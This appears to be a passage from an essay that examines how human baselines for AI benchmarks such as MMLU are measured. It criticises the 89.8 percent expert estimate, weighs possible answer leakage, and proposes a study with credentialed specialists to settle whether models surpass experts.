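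Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested many more people on only five subjects. They used 396 questions that had passed Gema and colleagues' check for errors and a second check of their own. Their main study had 650 participants from the US, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each got $5 plus ten cents per correct answer, and promised not to use outside tools. Participants answered some questions alone and others with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. Their scores without help were:

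| Subject | Group with chatbot 1 | Group with chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 81% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 45% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 40% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 46% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points. Both groups came from the same pool of people, so the 12-point gap in college mathematics is probably mostly due to chance.

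The scores for moral scenarios are the most useful for judging the 89.8 percent estimate, because ordinary people are arguably the experts on widespread moral intuitions. They agreed with the answer key about three quarters of the time. If Hendrycks and colleagues guessed about 90 percent for this subject, their guess was more than ten points too high for them.

### Measured scores on other tests

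The closest measured equivalent of MMLU's panel of specialists comes from *MMMU* (2023), a test with images that covers 30 university subjects. *MMMU* recruited 90 final-year students, three per subject, who each answered 30 questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks. The overall scores were 76.2 percent for the "worst" experts, 82.6 for the "medium" ones and 88.6 for the "best". Because no student answered questions in more than one subject, each of these scores must combine the results of many people. Readers at least know that "expert" here means an undergraduate with a textbook. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor, returns to human scores labelled "estimated".

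Even within one field, experts' scores depend a lot on whether the questions come from their own specialty. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of reasoning in chemistry, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3 percent. One scored 94.1 percent on questions from his own area. On 94.0 percent of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the official answer, so a majority vote would have scored at least 94 percent. A model that scored 85 percent would be well above or well below expert level on this test, depending on which figure one uses.

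Tests built from real exams can use the results of the people who sat them. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a Korean counterpart to MMLU with 45 subjects, reports an average candidate score of 62.6 percent, based on results for about 90 percent of its exams. Most of the licensing exams require 80 percent to pass, so Son and colleagues treated 80 percent as the minimum for an expert and expected the best experts to score close to 100.

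That threshold is a problem because Son and colleagues filled their test set with the questions candidates had found hardest, and someone who gets 80 percent on a whole exam would get less on those. They did warn against comparing models directly with the human average, because some exams attract more professional candidates than others. They wrote that testing people themselves might have solved this, but that they didn't have the budget.

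*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives an average human score of 67 percent and a top score of 91 percent for a set of 20 tasks, mostly from admission and qualification exams. For several exams, these figures are the scores of the average candidate and the top 1 percent, rescaled so that full marks equal 100. For the SAT, an American college admissions test, they are 66 and 94 percent. The paper uses this same pair of scores for the mathematics questions, the English reading questions, and the reading questions with their passages removed. Nobody took the reading test without the passages, and a person who did would surely have scored lower.

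### Why measuring is not enough

Having people answer the questions doesn't guarantee a good baseline either. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and for the reading test SQuAD. The best systems had beaten those scores on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

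On almost all SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only part of the test. On one task they answered 100 questions, about 3 percent of those given to the systems. For most tasks, the human score came from a majority vote of several people, which cancels out individual mistakes, but for one it was the average of individual scores. In the first version of SQuAD, the researchers counted one person's answer as the human attempt and the other people's answers as the truth, which probably made people look worse than they were.

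Pay for the people who set the human baselines ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and was unreported for some tasks. On one reading task with unreported pay, people got 18.2 percent of the answers wrong, although each was a choice between only two options. Tedeschi and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys and missing details about the participants. They concluded that these baselines can't support claims of superhuman performance.

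A more careful baseline can still be ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams on 23 very hard problems. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet but not AI. The average team solved 19 percent, and at least one team solved 35 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems, or 22 percent, which beat the average team by less than one problem.

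The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full test. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the human score rose to about 30 percent for the average team and 52 percent for all teams combined. The organisers settled on a range of 30 to 50 percent, which is wide for a baseline with known participants, prizes and a time limit.

### The estimate against a reporting standard

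*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The section on human scores would suit almost any test and draws on work by Wei and colleagues about human baselines. For instance, it recommends that researchers calculate beforehand how many participants they need.

STREAM has one set of requirements for reports with a human baseline and another for reports without one. The 89.8 percent estimate belongs in the second group, but since people so often cite it as a baseline, it is worth going through both:

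| STREAM's requirement | The 89.8 percent estimate |
|---|---|
| *With a human baseline* | |
| Number of participants and their qualifications | No participants; "expert" means a 95th-percentile exam candidate where figures exist |
| Recruitment | None; the candidates had signed up for real exams |
| Summary statistics | One average, without the 57 figures behind it |
| Uncertainty | No error range |
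| Differences between the human test and the AI test | No discussion of how real exams differ from MMLU's questions |
| Time and tools | Presumably those of each exam, but the paper doesn't list them |
| Motivation and time per question | No information |
| *Without a human baseline* | |
| Reason for not having one | No reason |
| Another point of comparison, with an explanation | Yes, in one sentence |
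| Main uncertainties | The words "approximately" and "educated guess", but no indication of size |

The estimate arguably meets STREAM's minimum for one of the two criteria if it is treated as a substitute for a baseline, but it would fail nearly every item if treated as a baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues could not have followed STREAM, which came out more than four years later. Their approach does have an advantage in motivation, because candidates in a licensing exam have a career at stake, whereas Chang and colleagues could offer ten cents per answer. That bonus raised accuracy by only about three points in their pilots.

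When a report leaves out human scores, readers can't tell from it how the model compares with people. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the model only with other Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published expert scores to the chart and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect, though, because the experts had taken a harder version of a virology test than the model had.

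### Where models stand now

Models have since passed 90 percent on MMLU by a clearer margin. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA's *MMLU* page lists a top score of 92.4 percent with the usual five-shot procedure. (It also labels the 89.8 percent estimate "Human Expert" and "Specialist avg".)

Scores can't go much higher than that. Because some of MMLU's questions are faulty, even someone who knew every answer would score only about 95 to 97 percent, under the same assumptions about guessing as before. A difference of a point or two between top models could easily come from how they answer the faulty questions.

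This is why researchers have moved on to harder tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan et al., 2026) cites AI scores above 90 percent on MMLU as a reason for creating Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge. In late 2026, the best evidence that AI can work at expert level comes from outside these tests, such as from machine-checked proofs that solve open mathematical problems. These proofs don't need a human baseline because mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve the problems.

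### The case for "surpasses human experts"

Someone who claims today that models surpass human experts on MMLU has a much better case than Google had in December 2023. A score of 92.4 percent exceeds the estimate by 2.6 points, or about 365 questions, while Gemini Ultra exceeded it by about 34 questions.

Errors in the estimate could close that gap, but only barely. If the guesses were 5 points too low, as in the earlier example, the correct figure would be 92.3 percent, and faulty questions would lower the specialists' actual score to between 88 and 90 percent. The best models therefore probably have higher raw scores than a panel of top exam candidates would, even if the estimate was rather too low.

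The case is stronger still for individuals. Few people, if any, could reach 90 percent across all 57 subjects, and the highest reported individual score is the trivia expert's 84 percent. But "surpasses human experts" suggests to most readers that a model would beat a lawyer on legal questions and a virologist on virology. An overall average can't show that, because a model could be far ahead in some subjects and behind in others.

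The other difficulty is that models may have memorised some of MMLU's answers in training, as Gema and colleagues suspected. A simple calculation shows how much leakage it would take to explain the models' lead. Suppose that a model has memorised a share $c$ of the answers and gets a share $a$ of the remaining questions right. Its score is then

$$S = c + (1-c)\,a, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{S-a}{1-a}.$$

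With $S = 0.924$ and $a = 0.898$, $c$ is about 0.25, so a model whose true accuracy equalled the estimate would need to have memorised about a quarter of the test to score 92.4 percent. To match Gemini Ultra's 90.04 percent, it would need to have memorised only 2.4 percent of the test.

A quarter is a lot, but nobody can rule it out from the scores alone. Son and colleagues checked whether models could reproduce KMMLU's questions, found that they couldn't, and concluded that leakage was unlikely. But a model could have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, so testing models on new questions would be a more convincing check.

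### A study that would settle it

A study could measure expert accuracy on MMLU directly by having five specialists in each of its 57 subjects answer 40 questions in their subject. It would need 285 people and 2,280 questions. Gema and colleagues have already checked enough questions for this, since even virology, the subject with the most errors, had 43 sound ones in their sample. A second check, like the one for *ChatBench*, would catch some of the errors they missed.

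The researchers would have to verify the specialists' qualifications, because people's own descriptions aren't reliable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5 percent, and those who didn't scored 69.0 percent. Local students trained in the subject scored 80.8 percent, although English wasn't their first language. For MMLU, a specialist could be someone with a relevant degree and at least five years of work in the field. No such person exists for subjects such as "miscellaneous" and "moral scenarios", so the researchers should report scores for those subjects separately.

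Each specialist would also answer ten new, unpublished questions in the same subject, bringing the total to 50. Two hours would allow almost two and a half minutes per question. Neither people nor models would have web access, and both would get a calculator where the original exam allows one. The specialists would earn a bonus for correct answers, and someone would have to supervise them so that they couldn't ask a chatbot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people who saw GPT-3.5's answers before giving their own scored 51 percent, almost the same as the model's 52. At $200 an hour, the rate in one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, the basic fees would come to $114,000.

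The error range follows from how much specialists and questions vary. If specialists in the same subject differ with a standard deviation of 9 points, as candidates in the medical licensing exam roughly do, and average 87 percent, the standard error of the overall score is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{57}\left(\frac{0.09^2}{5} + \frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{40}\right)} \approx 0.009.$$

That gives a 95 percent range of about plus or minus 1.7 points. For a single subject, the range would be about plus or minus 13 points, so the study could compare models with the whole panel but not with one group of experts, such as lawyers. A proper comparison with lawyers would require more lawyers and more questions.

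If the best models beat the specialists by at least three points on the old questions and by a similar amount on the new ones, measurements would support the claim that they surpass experts on MMLU. The new questions alone would give a margin of error of about three points, so confirming a smaller lead would require more new questions. If the models were ahead only on the old questions, leakage would be the most likely explanation.
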